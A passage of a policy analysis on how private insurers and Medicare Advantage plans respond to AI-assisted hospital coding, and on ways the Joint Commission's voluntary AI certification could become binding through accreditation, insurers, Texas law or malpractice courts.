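The False Claims Act does not protect private insurers when they spend their own customers' premiums, so they mostly rely on contracts and payment policies. The publicly known policies generally target the billing code, regardless of what produced it. Examples include automated downcoding of office visits and stricter definitions of a disease. The AHA complains that many Medicare Advantage plans no longer cover early treatment for sepsis. This would reduce what hospitals gain from tools that flag possible cases early, and would penalise hospitals that correctly recognised an infection before it became severe.

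If a Medicare Advantage plan decides that a patient did not need inpatient care, the patient has a right to appeal. According to the AHA, some plans now classify such decisions as payment disputes under the hospital's contract, which takes them outside that appeals process. In September 2025 the AHA asked Aetna to withdraw a policy that based payment for inpatient stays on their severity.

Plans defend such policies by citing a clause in federal law that stops Medicare from dictating prices in their contracts with hospitals. The AHA replies that the clause does not let plans avoid Medicare's coverage rules. Medicare officials have partly supported this view by treating a refusal to pay for the level of care provided as a coverage decision, but the AHA says the practice continues.

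Insurers could write contracts that require a hospital to disclose its AI coding tools, give auditors the tools' logs, or accept a lower base rate if its share of complex cases rises faster than an agreed limit. No such term seems to be public, though contracts between hospitals and insurers are usually confidential. Access to the logs would be the best of these terms because it would help separate real diagnoses from false ones, whereas a limit on complex cases would cut payments for both.

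### How a voluntary certification could become compulsory

No law or payer seems to have made the Joint Commission's AI certification compulsory by December 2026. Four routes could give it more force.

The quickest way to bind hospitals to some of the certification's requirements would be for the Joint Commission to add them to its accreditation standards, which it has not done. Yoo and colleagues expect that accreditors, regulators and professional bodies may eventually want hospitals to align with the guidance. If the Joint Commission did add requirements, a hospital could switch to another accreditor or a state inspection, so the Joint Commission has a commercial reason to start with those that most hospitals already meet.

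Insurers could also require the certificate. A malpractice insurer might offer certified hospitals a discount, but it would want evidence that they have fewer claims, and none exists because so few hospitals are certified. A health insurer worried about coding would benefit less, since the certificate may not cover billing tools.

State law could reward certification without requiring it. The Texas act that took effect in January 2026 similarly rewards organisations for following other frameworks. An organisation has a defence against action by the state's attorney general if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for generative AI or another recognised one. A hospital might argue that the Joint Commission's standards qualify, but this is untested. The defence would not stop a patient from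 suing for malpractice.

Courts could give the standards weight even if no legislature acts. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, a 1965 case about a young man who lost a leg after poor treatment of a fracture, the Illinois Supreme Court let the jury consider accreditation standards as evidence of what the hospital should have done. A patient harmed by an AI tool could use the 2025 guidance in the same way. The hospital would argue that the guidance is voluntary and that almost no hospital holds the certificate. That argument will weaken if certification becomes common, and even now it is not a complete defense, because courts can find that a whole industry has been careless.

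The certificate can also count against the hospital. If the policy the hospital showed the reviewer requires monthly checks of scribe notes and nobody did them, the woman with the penicillin allergy could use that policy as evidence of what the hospital considered reasonable.
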